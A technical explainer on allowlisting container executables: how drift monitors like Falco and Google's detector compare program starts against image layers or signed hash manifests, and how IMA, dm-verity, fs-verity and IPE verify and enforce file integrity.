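# Allowlisting container executables: what it reveals about supply-chain attacks, container escapes and AI agents

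## What is compared when a container's executables are allowlisted?

Allowlisting container executables is a security technique in which a monitor checks each program that starts in a container against the container's image, and reports or blocks any program that did not come from it. The image is the package of files from which the container starts. Its contents are fixed, so the operator can know in advance every program file the container will hold. Vendors usually sell the technique as drift detection. Microsoft's *Binary drift detection and blocking*, the documentation for one such product, defines binary drift as the running of an executable that did not come from the original image, and adds that the cause may be legitimate or may be an attack. Determining which requires evidence beyond the comparison.

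### Images, layers and the writable layer

On an ordinary server, many programs share one set of files. A container gives an application, or one component of it, a separate view of the operating system with its own file tree. All containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system that starts programs and controls the hardware. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual life cycle. Developers assemble an application's programs and libraries into an image, test it, sign it and send it to a registry, a service that stores images and distributes copies. An orchestrator, a tool for managing many containers, pulls the image from the registry and starts containers from it. Starting a container doesn't change the image,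 so all containers started from one image begin with the same files.

An image holds its files in a stack of layers, each recording what one step of the build added, changed or removed. The bottom layer might hold a minimal Linux system, the next Python, and the top the organisation's own code. In the Java example in Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification*, the layers hold the system libraries and the application's dependencies, and a separate configuration file sets the properties of the process that will run. When the container starts, the container software merges the layers into what looks from inside like a single file tree, where a file in a higher layer hides any file at the same path in a lower one.

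All of the image's layers are read-only. The container software adds a writable layer on top of them, which is empty at first. Any file that the running container creates goes in this layer. If the container modifies a file from the image, the modified copy also goes there, and the original stays intact underneath. Deleting the container deletes its writable layer. Volumes, which are storage areas that the operator attaches from outside, belong to neither the image nor the writable layer. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend this kind of external storage for any data that has to outlive the container.

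The writable layer therefore holds more or less the difference between the container and its image, which is generally called drift. Sysdig's *Drift Detection Policy*, another vendor's documentation, uses the word for any departure of a running environment from the state that developers checked into version control. Nearly every container drifts in that wide sense, since a log file or a cached page is enough. Binary drift is much narrower. It occurs only when a program file runs that the image did not contain, typically one that a process downloaded or compiled after the container started, or when an image file runs that has since changed.

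### How Linux starts a program

A downloaded program has no effect until a process runs it. On Linux, a process ordinarily does this by making a request to the kernel named execve. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *execve(2)*, the request contains the path of a file, a list of arguments and a list of environment settings. For example, a shell, which carries out typed commands, can run a program by making a copy of itself that calls execve with the path of the program's file. The kernel finds the file, checks that the process has permission to execute it and determines its format. It then replaces the calling process's code and data with those of the new program, so a successful call never returns.

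This is a convenient moment for the comparison because the kernel has identified the file but has not yet run any of its instructions. Software that observes program starts (a sensor) can therefore check where the file came from, or what it contains, before it runs.

A check on program starts covers the program file but leaves out much of what the program then reads. According to its manual, execve can run two kinds of file: a binary executable, which holds machine instructions, or a script, a text file whose first line names an interpreter. When given a script, the kernel starts the interpreter and passes it the script's path as an argument, so the program that starts is, for example, Python, which then reads the script. Many binary executables also depend on shared libraries, which a linker loads into memory at startup without an execve call for each.

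### Image manifest and file manifest

Two quite different documents go by the name of manifest, and only one of them can support a check on single programs.

The Open Container Initiative, an industry body, maintains the common format for images. Under its *OCI Image Spec*, a machine finds an image by name, downloads it, verifies it by hash and unpacks it. A cryptographic hash, or digest, is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the value, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice produce a second file with the same value. The specification's source code, in a copy hosted by NetApp, shows that the image manifest refers to one configuration object by digest and lists the layers. The real manifest examined in mkdev's *The Standards Behind the Modern Container Images* gives a size, a media type (the kind of content) and a digest for the configuration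 and for every layer.

The manifest also has a digest, and OpenTelemetry's *OCI*, a page of naming conventions for monitoring data, describes it as the value by which a container image is known. This digest fixes the contents of the manifest, which in turn fixes each layer and the bytes of every file inside it. An organisation that has approved an image by digest can therefore confirm that a machine pulled exactly that image.

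Verifying a layer's digest on download does not help with a program that starts an hour later. The digest covers an archive of what may be thousands of files, and nobody can work out from that one value whether a given program was among them. The verification also happens before the container has written anything, so if an intruder puts a new tool into a running container, the image manifest does not change and every digest in it still matches.

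Checking individual programs requires finer-grained data, such as a file manifest, which lists the executable files in the image with a hash for each. To build the manifest, a tool unpacks the layers in order, applies each layer's replacements and deletions, and hashes the executables that remain. When a program starts, the sensor compares its hash with the list (the hash test). The manifest also needs protection, which signing provides.

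The other option is to keep no list and trust whatever the image contains, so that approving the image approves every program in it. The sensor then only has to check whether the program file is in a read-only layer or in the writable one (the layer-origin test). The open-source monitor Falco has a rule of this type, and according to Sysdig's documentation, its drift policy relies on overlays, the stacked file systems just described.

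### Allowlists, denylists and the NIST guides

Both tests are forms of allowlisting, which is older than containers in their present form. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published as NIST Special Publication 800-167, uses the earlier terms whitelist and blacklist. An allowlist names the applications and components that may be present or active on a machine according to a defined baseline. A denylist names things already associated with malicious activity. Antivirus software traditionally blocks what is on a denylist and permits everything else, whereas allowlisting blocks everything that is not on the allowlist. Sedgewick and colleagues judge allowlisting significantly more effective than conventional antivirus against unknown malware, though they give no figures. Malware newly written for a single target is not yet on any denylist, but allowlisting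 blocks it because it is not on the target's allowlist either.

Google Cloud applies both kinds of list to the same event. Its *Added Binary Executed* describes an alert for any program that was not part of the original container image, which is an allowlist result. Google rates this alert low in severity. If the program's hash also matches known malware, which is a denylist result, the service issues a separate finding with "Malicious" in its name. The allowlist alert can catch a tool that no analyst has examined, but it gives much less information about the tool.

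Allowlisting has been laborious on ordinary machines, and the 2015 guide explains why. Whoever builds the list has to choose what identifies a program. A path is weak on its own because a malicious file placed in an approved directory is approved too. A filename is weaker still. A hash identifies content reliably but changes with each patch, so an organisation that patches quickly may find its own updated software blocked as unknown. Many products let the administrator name trusted updaters, programs whose changes are added to the list automatically, which saves work by extending trust to whatever the updater installs. The guide recommends starting the list by scanning a clean host that no end user has touched, since scanning a used machine may put malware on the list. It finds allowlisting most practical on centrally managed machines with a consistent workload, and warns that organisations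 will need dedicated staff to maintain it.

Containers remove much of this labour. An image is already similar to a clean host, because it is a defined set of files that nobody has used yet. Its workload is consistent because, in the design that Chandramouli and colleagues describe, each component has a single well-defined function and its image should include only the executables and libraries that the application requires. The most important difference is how software is updated. On a server, an administrator patches the running system and then has to update the list. With containers, developers build a new image, which has its own contents and therefore its own list, and the orchestrator destroys the old container and starts a new one. Chandramouli and colleagues regard this immutability, the practice of deploying containers and leaving them unchanged, as what most distinguishes container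 technology from others. They also observe that organisations may go from quarterly releases to weekly or daily ones, a pace at which nobody could maintain a list of hashes by hand.

The public draft of NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* (Special Publication 800-190), whose final release NIST (2017) announced on 25 September of that year, already contains the central idea. In a passage on forensics, the draft gives the example of a container launched to run a web server that suddenly starts a mail relay. It states that the new process was very clearly not part of the original image, and that this would be much harder to tell on a traditional platform, where the operating system and applications are less separate. This inference is a little too quick. Images often carry programs that their main application never uses, so a surprising process may still come from a file in the image.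 The hash test and the layer-origin test decide only whether the file came from the image, not whether the program suits the container's purpose.

Immutability is also a practice, not a property of every container. By default, the writable layer accepts new files, and an engineer can install a package into a running container much as on any server. Google gives this as its reason for the low severity rating, since the organisation might not be following the practice. STIG Viewer's *Container Platform Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a third-party copy of US defence requirements, is stricter. It describes attempts to change the root filesystem (the container's main file tree) as usually malicious, and proposes making that filesystem read-only. Such a change is probably an attack if everyone in the organisation follows the practice, but otherwise it may be a routine repair.

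### An example with three programs

Suppose an organisation approves an image that contains three programs: a web server, a shell and Python. It starts a container from the image. Later, a process in the container downloads a compiled program into /tmp, a directory for temporary files that is in the writable layer in this example, and the shell starts the program.

| Program that starts | Where its file lies | Result of the check |
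|---|---|---|
| Web server | Image layer | Accepted |
| Shell | Image layer | Accepted |
| Python | Image layer | Accepted |
| Downloaded program in /tmp | Writable layer | Reported |

The layer-origin test reports the downloaded file because of the layer it is in, and the hash test reports it because its hash is missing from the file manifest. Both tests examine program starts, so neither reports the file until something tries to run it.

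If a process overwrites the web server's file with a different version and starts it again, both the layer-origin test and the hash test report it, even though its name and path are approved. If a process copies the unaltered shell into /tmp and runs the copy, the layer-origin test reports it because the copy is in the writable layer. A hash test that ignores paths accepts the copy because, as Sedgewick and colleagues note, a file's hash doesn't depend on its name or location. "From the approved image" can therefore refer to the file's location or to its content. If the download is a Python script that the container's own Python runs, both tests accept the start because the program that starts is Python.

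### What follows from a report

When a program starts in the container, the sensor checks whether it is one of the executables in the approved image, comparing either its content or its location. If the sensor works correctly and its record of the image is accurate, any program it reports is not one of those executables. The program was added or altered after approval, or brought in from outside the image.

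The file in /tmp is not necessarily harmful. It could be an intruder's tool or a diagnostic program that an engineer fetched to trace a fault, and the check would return the same result for both. Google's instructions for responding to its alert are to rebuild the image with the binary included if it was meant to be in the container, and otherwise to contact the project's owner and stop or delete the container. The person who reads the alert has to find out which case applies by looking at other alerts from about the same time, looking at the program's arguments, or asking whoever runs the application.

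Membership of *A* also doesn't show that a program is safe. It means that the program was in the image when somebody approved it, and approval is only as reliable as the examination behind it. NIST's draft describes an attacker who learns which public image a target uses and prepares a malicious version of it. If the target approves that version, a file manifest derived from the image would list the malware, with a correct hash, among the approved programs in *A*. For this case, the draft recommends accepting only trusted images and scanning them for malware, both of which happen before the container starts. An image without malware can still have a web server in *A* with a security flaw, and an intruder who exploits the flaw may then use the image's shell and Python, which are also in *A*.

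How much the check can detect therefore depends on what the image contains. If the web server in the example works without a shell or Python, the developers can leave both out. Any shell that later starts in that container is an unexpected executable, and the check reports it without any change to its rule.

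## How does a monitor tell that a program was not in the image?

The layer-origin test checks whether a program's file is in the image's read-only layers or in the writable layer. The file's path does not show this, because the container software has merged all the layers into one directory tree. However, the Linux kernel has to fetch each file from the layer that holds it, so a sensor in the kernel can look up the file's layer when the program starts.

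### Finding the layer that holds a file

Container software commonly merges the layers with overlayfs, a file system built into Linux. *Overlay Filesystem*, Brown's kernel documentation for it, describes an upper and a lower part, which in a container are the writable layer and the stack of image layers. When a process opens a file, overlayfs searches both parts and uses the upper copy if both have one. When a process deletes an image file, overlayfs puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper part, and later searches skip the file underneath. Many containers can share one copy of the image's layers on disk, while each writes to its own upper layer.

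In the earlier example, a shell starts a program that a process has downloaded into /tmp. The shell calls execve with the file's path. The kernel resolves the path through overlayfs and finds the file in the upper part, since the image has no such file. The sensor reads this from the kernel's record of the file and reports the program start. When the shell starts Python instead, overlayfs finds the file in an image layer and the sensor reports nothing. This works without the operator preparing a list of files or the sensor reading the program's contents.

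However, the test works only with overlayfs. Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs*, the reference for the data that Falco's rules can use, warns that the layer field is reliable only from Linux 3.18 onwards, the version that introduced overlayfs. Some container software can merge layers by other means. The test then raises no alerts, and an operator could easily conclude, wrongly, that a container has not drifted. The test also misses programs that are on a mounted volume or exist only in memory, because they are outside the overlay.

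### Falco's rule, condition by condition

Falco applies the test in a rule named "Drop and execute new binary in container", which is on by default. The rule is one of 25 that are labelled "stable" and come with the standard release, out of 90 listed in an overview that Falco's maintainers updated in July 2025. As written in Falco's *Default Rules*, it raises an alert only if all five of its conditions hold.

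| Condition in the rule | When it holds |
|---|---|
| `spawned_process` | A process has just started a program |
| `container` | The process is in a container, not directly on the host |
| `proc.is_exe_upper_layer=true` | The program's file is in the writable layer |
| `not container.image.repository in (known_drop_and_execute_containers)` | The container's image is not on the operator's list of exempt images |
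| `not known_drop_and_execute_activities` | The event is not an activity that the operator has exempted |

The first two conditions select the events to test, the third performs the entire layer-origin test, and the last two encode what the operator knows about the local environment.

The two exceptions differ a good deal in what they give up. Some images run programs that they fetch or build after starting, and their owners know this. Putting such an image on the exempt list stops the alerts, but the exemption covers every program in every container from that repository, so an intruder's tool in one of them raises no alert from this rule. An exempted activity can be much narrower, for instance one known installer writing to one directory. When Douglas (2024), in *Container Drift Detection with Falco*, printed the rule, it had only the list of images, and the maintainers have since added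 the second exception. They also suggest leaving out non-production namespaces, the named divisions of a Kubernetes cluster in which developers try things out. (Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator.)

### What the alert records

Because the condition is so simple, the alert itself has to supply most of what a person needs to judge the event. Falco records the program's path and command line, its parent and grandparent processes, the user, the working directory, whether a terminal was attached, and when the container started. It also records the program file's modification time (mtime), which changes when a process writes to the file, and its change time (ctime), which changes both then and when a process alters the file's status, such as its owner or permissions. Finally, it records the interval between the ctime and the start of the program.

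Suppose the container in the example started at 09:00. The download arrives at 14:02:10, a process makes the file executable in the same second, and the shell starts it at 14:02:12. The alert then shows a ctime five hours after the container started and two seconds before the program ran. If the grandparent process is the web server and no terminal is attached, an intruder may well have exploited the server to fetch and run a tool. A terminal and an engineer's account would suggest that somebody was debugging.

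These times provide only limited evidence. In *Falco 0.34.0 a.k.a. "The Honeybee"*, which announced the release that introduced these fields, Guerra, Terzolo and colleagues point out that making a file executable changes its ctime, but so do other status changes, and the time alone can't show which change occurred. They present the times as a way to narrow an investigation and still expect defenders to monitor file operations.

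An earlier version of the rule relied more on the times. In design notes from 2022, a Falco contributor proposed two thresholds in addition to the layer condition: the file's ctime had to be at least ten seconds after the container started, and the program had to start within an hour of that ctime. The first would have avoided alerts about files that a container sets up just after starting, and the second would have focused alerts on files that somebody had just added. Both left gaps. For example, a tool that lay unused for more than an hour after its last change would have raised no alert. The published rule has neither threshold, so it reports the program however long it has been there and includes the times in the alert.

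### Watching program starts instead of file changes

Falco's earlier drift rules detected the creation of executable files. Douglas prints two of them. One raises an alert when a process in a container creates a file that already has execute permission. The other raises an alert when a process uses chmod, the operation that changes a file's permissions, to give execute permission to the file's owner, its group or everyone else.

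Both rules report preparation. An installer that unpacks fifty programs can set off fifty alerts even if nobody ever runs one of them. Taken literally, the chmod condition also matches a change to a directory, where the same permission bit controls who may enter, so ordinary housekeeping in a start-up script can trigger it. Douglas concedes that the chmod rule can be very noisy and that the file-creation rule relies on ambiguous signals from the kernel. He recommends the newer rule in place of the chmod rule, which he would keep mainly for auditing, for example of files in /tmp. (He describes the file-creation rule as enabled by default, although the text he prints has it disabled.)

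According to the 2022 design notes, the change came about after three contributors separately concluded that Falco needed better information from the kernel when a process starts, and that it didn't yet handle the old trick of dropping a file and running it well. One contributor also observed that execve-family calls are rare compared with calls that concern files and directories, so a slightly slower check on each one adds little total overhead.

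The newer rule applies no matter how a file became executable, but its alert comes later. If an intruder has downloaded a tool but not yet used it, the newer rule produces no alert, while the older ones might have caught the tool on arrival. That is probably a good tradeoff for an operator who has to read the alerts, since an unused tool has done nothing yet and most new executable files in a busy container are presumably harmless.

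### Why a name is weak evidence

Checking program names against a list of those a container should run is unreliable, because a process has several names, and the process or whoever starts it can choose some of them. According to Falco's field reference, the process name is a label that the kernel cuts to 16 characters, and a process can give itself a custom one, as Java applications often do. The first command-line argument usually repeats the program's name, but the caller can set it to any text. Only the executable path comes from the kernel's record of the file, with symbolic links (files that point to other files) already resolved.

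Datadog's *Linux Agent attributes and helpers*, the reference for another vendor's sensor, separates these in a similar way. It lists different attributes for the process label, the first argument, the file's name and the file's path. It also lists attributes for whether the file is in the upper layer, its change and modification times, and, marked as experimental, its hashes and the software package that supplied it. The two independent products therefore record much the same evidence, and both treat the layer as a separate attribute of the file.

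Even a correct path shows only where a file is, not what it contains, so a list of approved paths still accepts the web server's file after a process has overwritten it with another program. The layer-origin test detects the replacement because it checks which layer the file came from, which the merged path doesn't show.

Matching by name still helps find software that nobody is trying to disguise. Package managers, the tools that install software on Linux, usually come with the image, so the layer-origin test accepts them. Falco has a separate rule that matches them by name, and its maintainers recommend using it as background when investigating an alert from the layer rule. If an alert for the package manager comes a minute before an alert for a new program, somebody, possibly an intruder, probably installed the program by hand.

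### When an unchanged program is in the writable layer

The layer-origin test can also report a program whose content is identical to the approved one. This happens because overlayfs copies an image file to the writable layer before a process changes it, a step Brown calls copy-up. Overlayfs creates any missing parent directories there, creates the file with the same owner, permissions and modification time, copies the data and then copies any extended attributes (extra labels attached to the file).

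A change to a file's content triggers a copy-up, but according to Brown's documentation, so does a change to its metadata, such as its permissions, or the creation of a hard link (a second name for the same file). Opening the file for both reading and writing also triggers one, even if the process writes nothing. Guerra and colleagues say the layer field means, in practice, that the program was introduced or modified after the container started. That is a fair summary of the most important cases, but "modified" has to include a change of permissions, and the summary doesn't cover a file that was opened for reading and writing but never written to.

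This can easily happen in ordinary use, for example when a start-up script gives the web server's directory to a new owner so that the server can run without administrator rights. When a file's owner changes, overlayfs copies the file into the writable layer, even if it is a program. When the web server starts a few seconds later, the layer-origin test reports it, although its contents match the approved image. The ten-second threshold in the 2022 draft would have suppressed this alert. Under the published rule, the operator needs to add an exception or set the owner when building the image.

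Copy-up preserves the mtime, so the copied web server may have an mtime from months before the container existed and a ctime from a few seconds after the container started. That combination fits a change of permissions or owner but does not prove one, because a process can also set a file's mtime directly. Falco's reference lists the system call for this among the things that alter mtime. A hash test settles the question by comparing the file's content with the approved original.

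When overlayfs's optional metacopy feature is on, changing a file's owner or permissions copies only its metadata into the writable layer. The data stays in the image layer until a process opens the file for writing. After such a change, the web server has an entry in the writable layer, but all of its machine code still comes from the image. A sensor that checks only for an entry in the writable layer would still report it.

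The table compares four ways of identifying a program in the same container. It assumes that overlayfs copies whole files and that the hash test ignores paths.

| Program that starts | By name | By path | Layer-origin test | Hash test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program saved as /tmp/python | Accepted | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Different program written over the web server | Accepted | Accepted | Reported | Reported |
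| Web server with only its permissions changed | Accepted | Accepted | Reported | Accepted |
| Unaltered copy of the shell in /tmp | Accepted | Reported | Reported | Accepted |

The layer-origin test reports all four. Whether the last two count as false alarms depends on what the operator wants to know. Neither involves new code, but in both, something in the container touched or copied a program after approval. That may be worth investigating if the owners mean to leave the container unchanged.

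The layer-origin test can also err by accepting a program that was not in the image. The lower layers are read-only from inside the container, but on the host they are usually ordinary directories, and a process with sufficient rights there can alter them. An altered program would pass the test because it would still be in an image layer. Brown describes an overlayfs option, off by default, that checks image files against recorded digests, which is again a comparison of content.

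### Where the sensor has to run

A sensor for this test needs the kernel to report when a program is starting and which layer holds its file. Falco's libraries collect their data mainly from system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, using either a kernel module or an eBPF probe. A kernel module is code that becomes part of the kernel. An eBPF probe is a small program that runs whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel accepts it only after a component called the verifier has checked that it is safe to run.

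Because of the verifier's restrictions, Falco's record of a program's path may stop after 24, 48 or 96 components (the directory names between the slashes), depending on the probe and the kernel version. But eBPF has become easier to deploy. Guerra and colleagues announced a newer probe that developers compile once for all supported kernels. Previously, operators sometimes had to build a driver for each machine. The newer probe requires Linux 5.8 or later, while the older one worked from version 4.14.

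Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so one sensor in that kernel can detect program starts in all of them. Programs inside the containers don't need any changes, and an intruder who controls only a container has no direct access to the sensor. This arrangement doesn't work for two kinds of container because they have their own kernels.

Kata Containers runs containers inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own guest kernel. A program that starts there makes its execve call to the guest kernel. The host kernel doesn't receive the call, so a sensor there can't detect it. The sensor has to be in the guest kernel, which also manages the overlay if the container's layers are merged there.

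Google's gVisor reaches a similar result without a full guest operating system. It is a user-space kernel, a program that runs as an ordinary process on the host and handles the container's system calls. When a shell in such a container starts a program, gVisor handles the request instead of the Linux kernel. A sensor in the host kernel observes only gVisor's own calls, which don't correspond one to one with the container's. Falco's build instructions accordingly list a component for gVisor separately from the kernel module and the eBPF probes. The rule requires both notice of the program start and the layer field, which refers to Linux's overlayfs. A source that reports program starts without an equivalent of that field therefore can't support the rule.

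An organisation that moves a service from ordinary containers to one of these designs for better isolation may therefore lose the check without any error message. The host sensor still works for the other containers, and the lack of alerts from the moved service looks the same as normal operation.

### From a kernel event to a finding at Google

Google Cloud's *Container Threat Detection overview* describes each step from a program starting to an entry appearing on an analyst's screen. The service covers nodes (the machines on which Kubernetes runs containers) that use Google's Container-Optimized OS. These nodes are virtual machines, so their ordinary containers share a guest kernel, and Google instruments that kernel.

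A helper program on the node picks up each event of interest. The helper runs as a DaemonSet, which means that Kubernetes runs one copy of it on every node. It adds information that identifies the container and sends the event to a detector service, which determines whether the event is an incident. If it is, the service writes a finding to Security Command Center, Google's console for security alerts, and optionally to the customer's logs.

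The Added Binary Executed detector also covers programs that differ from the image's version, and Google has a parallel detector for shared libraries. Both are off by default, so customers get no separate alert for this comparison unless they turn them on. Google also reports known malware, and distinguishes programs that were added, programs that were modified and programs that came with the image. It treats malware that came with the image as a sign that an attacker may have tampered with the image or the process that built it.

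Google attaches the container's details to a finding only on a best-effort basis. If Kubernetes and the container software don't deliver them in time, the finding can arrive without them, and an investigator then has to work out which container ran the program. The detector service also stores nothing when it finds no incident, and the data in the kernel and in the service is temporary. An analyst who learns a week later that a certain program was malicious therefore has no full record of program starts to search, unless another tool kept one.

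### Monitoring files from outside the guest

An attacker who breaks out of a container and gains full rights on the machine can stop a sensor in the kernel or falsify its reports. To guard against this, *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (Tan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) puts the containers in a virtual machine and the monitor outside it. The monitor works through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, so an attacker who takes over the whole virtual machine must still break out of it to reach the monitor.

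From outside the guest, the monitor can read the guest's memory only as raw bytes, and has to work out which bytes describe which file. Linux keeps a small record in memory for each file in use, with a count of its current users. Tan and colleagues place the records of the files they want to protect on separate memory pages and have the processor interrupt the guest whenever those pages are accessed. If the count rises, a process is opening a protected file. The monitor then identifies the process and its container, checks the access against a policy, and can block it.

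In tests, the prototype blocked changes to a web page and to a login program inside a container. It also blocked access to runc, a program outside the container that starts containers and that a known escape attack overwrites. The test simulated that attack by accessing the file. With 500 files monitored, read and write speeds in the container stayed within 2% of normal, and the average container start time rose from 550 to about 557 milliseconds. These figures come from a single desktop-class computer running Ubuntu 16.04, an old release, so they show that the method can add little overhead but not how it would perform on a crowded server.

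The method also requires more work from the operator than an eBPF probe does. It needs a modified guest kernel and changes to the container image, and the files it holds open can conflict with an application that needs exclusive access to them. Its main limitation for detecting unexpected executables is that it watches only chosen files. It could stop an intruder from overwriting the web server, because the operator can name that file in advance. But the downloaded program in /tmp is a new file, and the monitor won't react when it starts unless somebody has added it to the policy.

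## How is a list of approved file hashes made and enforced?

Unlike the layer-origin test, the hash test needs a file manifest and a mechanism on the machine that hashes programs and compares the hashes with the manifest. Linux has several such mechanisms. Some hash a whole file at once, while others hash one small block at a time. Not all of them can stop a program from running.

### From image layers to a signed list

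The tool that builds the manifest has to apply all the layers in order before it hashes anything. Suppose the image with the web server, shell and Python has three layers:

| Layer | What the layer changes | Program files in the tree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the shell, a compiler and version 1 of a library | Shell, compiler, library 1 |
| 2 | Adds Python | Shell, compiler, library 1, Python |
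| 3 | Adds the web server, deletes the compiler, replaces the library with version 2 | Shell, library 2, Python, web server |

The manifest should list only the four files that remain at the end. A tool that hashed every layer separately and pooled the results would also list the compiler and the old library. If the developers replaced the library because of a security flaw, the flawed version would still pass the hash test whenever it reappeared.

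The tool then has to decide which files count as executable. Execute permission is a poor guide, since some Linux distributions install shared libraries without it and programs load them anyway. Reading the start of each file works better, because compiled programs and libraries carry a standard marker there. Scripts have no reliable marker, and listing them helps only if something on the machine checks scripts when an interpreter reads them.

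After hashing the selected files, the tool adds the image's digest to the manifest, and the organisation signs the whole manifest with a private key. When a container starts, the sensor looks for the manifest with the digest of that container's image and verifies the signature with the matching public key. Without the digest, the sensor would also accept a validly signed manifest from another image, perhaps an older release with known flaws. Builds for Intel and ARM processors can share an image name but contain different program files, so each build needs its own manifest.

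A rebuild from unchanged source code may still need a new manifest, because compilers and packaging tools can write the time or a directory name into their output, which changes the hashes. It therefore makes sense for the build system to generate the manifest automatically after adding the last layer.

### Who has to be trusted

A valid signature shows that a holder of the key approved the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. The operator still relies on people and software at every step:

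| Step | What the operator relies on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building the image | The developers, the build machine and the packages they include | Malware enters the image and receives a correct hash |
| Deriving the manifest | The tool that unpacks the layers and hashes the files | The list omits an approved program or includes one from a discarded layer |
| Signing | Everyone who can use the private key | Somebody signs a list that contains an intruder's tool |
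| Finding the manifest | The container software that identifies the image | The sensor uses the list for a different image |
| Comparing hashes | The kernel and the sensor | A program runs without a proper check |

Because an image's layers are fixed, anyone who has the image and knows the selection rules can rebuild the manifest and check that it matches the original. This check doesn't detect a compromised build, since rebuilding the manifest from the same malicious image gives the same result.

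### IMA: recording a hash or refusing access

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as processes use them. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, it has three functions. Measurement keeps evidence for another machine to examine, appraisal can immediately deny access to a file, and audit adds file hashes to the system's security log.

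For measurement, the kernel hashes a file, appends the hash to a log and "extends" it into a register of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. To extend a register, the chip hashes its old value together with the new entry:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the new entry, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice, so the register's contents depend on every entry and on their order.

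A remote verifier requests the log and a quote, which is the register's value signed by the TPM. It recalculates the value from the log and checks that it matches the quote. If an intruder has removed the entry for a tool, the values differ. After a match, the verifier can compare the logged file hashes with the manifest. This is a form of attestation, in which a machine proves to a remote party what software it has loaded. Attestation by itself doesn't stop a program from running, as the program may have finished before the verifier looks at the log.

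In appraisal, the kernel compares a file with a reference stored in one of the file's extended attributes and denies access if they don't match. This requires neither a TPM nor a verifier. The reference can be a plain hash or a signature, which makes a large difference for allowlisting. With plain hashes, the kernel updates the reference after a process writes to the file, even in enforce mode, and it does the same for new files. If the policy covers these writes and a process replaces the web server, the kernel gives the replacement a valid hash. Plain hashes can therefore detect changes made while the system was off, but they don't record which files anyone approved.

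Signatures record approval if the private key is kept off the machine, because altering a signed file invalidates its signature and the local system can't make a new one. But appraisal accepts any file with a valid signature from a trusted key, including a program from a different image or an outdated version of the right program. According to the IMA documentation, only the verifier of the measurement log can detect outdated or unapproved software.

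IMA also covers files that a check on program starts would miss. Under the default rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* (2008), it measures every program that starts, every shared library or other file that a process maps into memory as executable, and every file that the root user opens for reading. The rules exempt several special file systems, including tmpfs, which keeps files in memory, so an operator whose containers use tmpfs for temporary files has to add a rule to have IMA measure those files.

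Computing a conventional IMA hash requires reading the whole file. IMA checks the file when a process first accesses it and, according to the documentation, does not cover later changes to the program in memory.

### Checking one block with a hash tree

Hashing a whole file is slow for large programs, and a process may use only a small part of the file. Two other kernel features, dm-verity and fs-verity, hash the data in blocks and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. dm-verity covers a whole read-only block device, meaning a disk, a partition or a disk image (Linux kernel documentation, *dm-verity*). fs-verity protects single files on a file system that otherwise accepts changes (Linux kernel documentation, *fs-verity*).

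For example, a 100 MiB file might be split into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and hashed with SHA-256. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so one block can hold 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes.

| Level | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 MiB / 4 KiB | 25,600 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 25,600 / 128 | 200 |
| Hashes of those 200 blocks | 200 / 128, rounded up | 2 |
| Hashes of those 2 blocks | 2 / 128, rounded up | 1 |

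The hash of the single block at the top is the root hash. The tree takes up 203 blocks, or 812 KiB, about 0.8% of the file's size. The dm-verity example in the kernel documentation uses a device 28% larger than this file, with 32,768 data blocks, but its tree has the same depth, with 256 + 2 + 1 hash blocks.

Suppose a process reads data block 20,000, with all numbering from 0. The kernel already has the trusted root hash and makes four comparisons:

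| The kernel hashes | It compares the result with |
|---|---|
| Data block 20,000 | Entry 32 of hash block 156 on the lowest hash level |
| Hash block 156 | Entry 28 of hash block 1 on the middle level |
| Hash block 1 on the middle level | Entry 1 of the top block |
| The top block | The trusted root hash |

If all four match, the data block is the original. Altering the data would also require altering its entry, which would change the hash of the block holding that entry, and so on up to the root. The kernel has hashed 16 KiB instead of 100 MiB, 6,400 times less data.

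Most reads need even less work. Once the kernel has verified hash block 156 and kept it in memory, it doesn't have to verify that block again to read any of the 128 data blocks it covers. Reading data block 20,001 then takes one hash and one comparison. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this shortcut applies to 127 of every 128 blocks in a sequential read, while random reads are slower.

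Both features check data as it is read from disk. Linux loads a program's pages when the program needs them, so an altered program may start normally and fail only when it reaches the changed part. With fs-verity, the kernel then returns an error or sends the process a signal that normally ends it. With dm-verity, the read normally fails too, but an administrator can choose to only log the corruption or to restart the machine. Another option verifies each data block only the first time it is read, which saves work but misses tampering that happens while the system is running.

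Neither dm-verity nor fs-verity restricts which programs may run. The root hash of a dm-verity device must come from a trusted place, such as a signed configuration, because the tree has no higher hash to check it against. With fs-verity, a process could replace a protected file with an unprotected one, and the kernel would read the new file unless another component required fs-verity protection.

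For a file manifest, fs-verity's main advantage is that the kernel can supply a protected file's digest in constant time, however large the file is. The digest covers a small record containing the file size and the hash tree's root hash and settings. It therefore differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the contents, and the manifest tool has to use the same method. Enabling fs-verity makes a file's contents read-only, but processes can still change its owner or permissions without affecting the digest. A copy of the file has no tree until somebody builds one.

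### IPE: a rule that can refuse execution

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a kernel module that can use either kind of tree to decide whether a program may run. The Linux kernel administrator's guide, *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, describes policies that deny all execution by default and then allow files with certain properties. A rule can name the root hash of a dm-verity device or the fs-verity digest of one file, or it can accept any device or file with a valid signature.

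Programs on a dm-verity device can run if the policy names the device's root hash, but a program downloaded to an ordinary writable disk can't. This resembles the layer-origin test, except that the contents are verified. One root hash approves every program on the device. Rules with fs-verity digests work more like a file manifest, with one entry per program. IPE applies the rules when a process starts a program or maps code from a file, so they cover shared libraries too. In permissive mode, IPE logs violations without blocking them.

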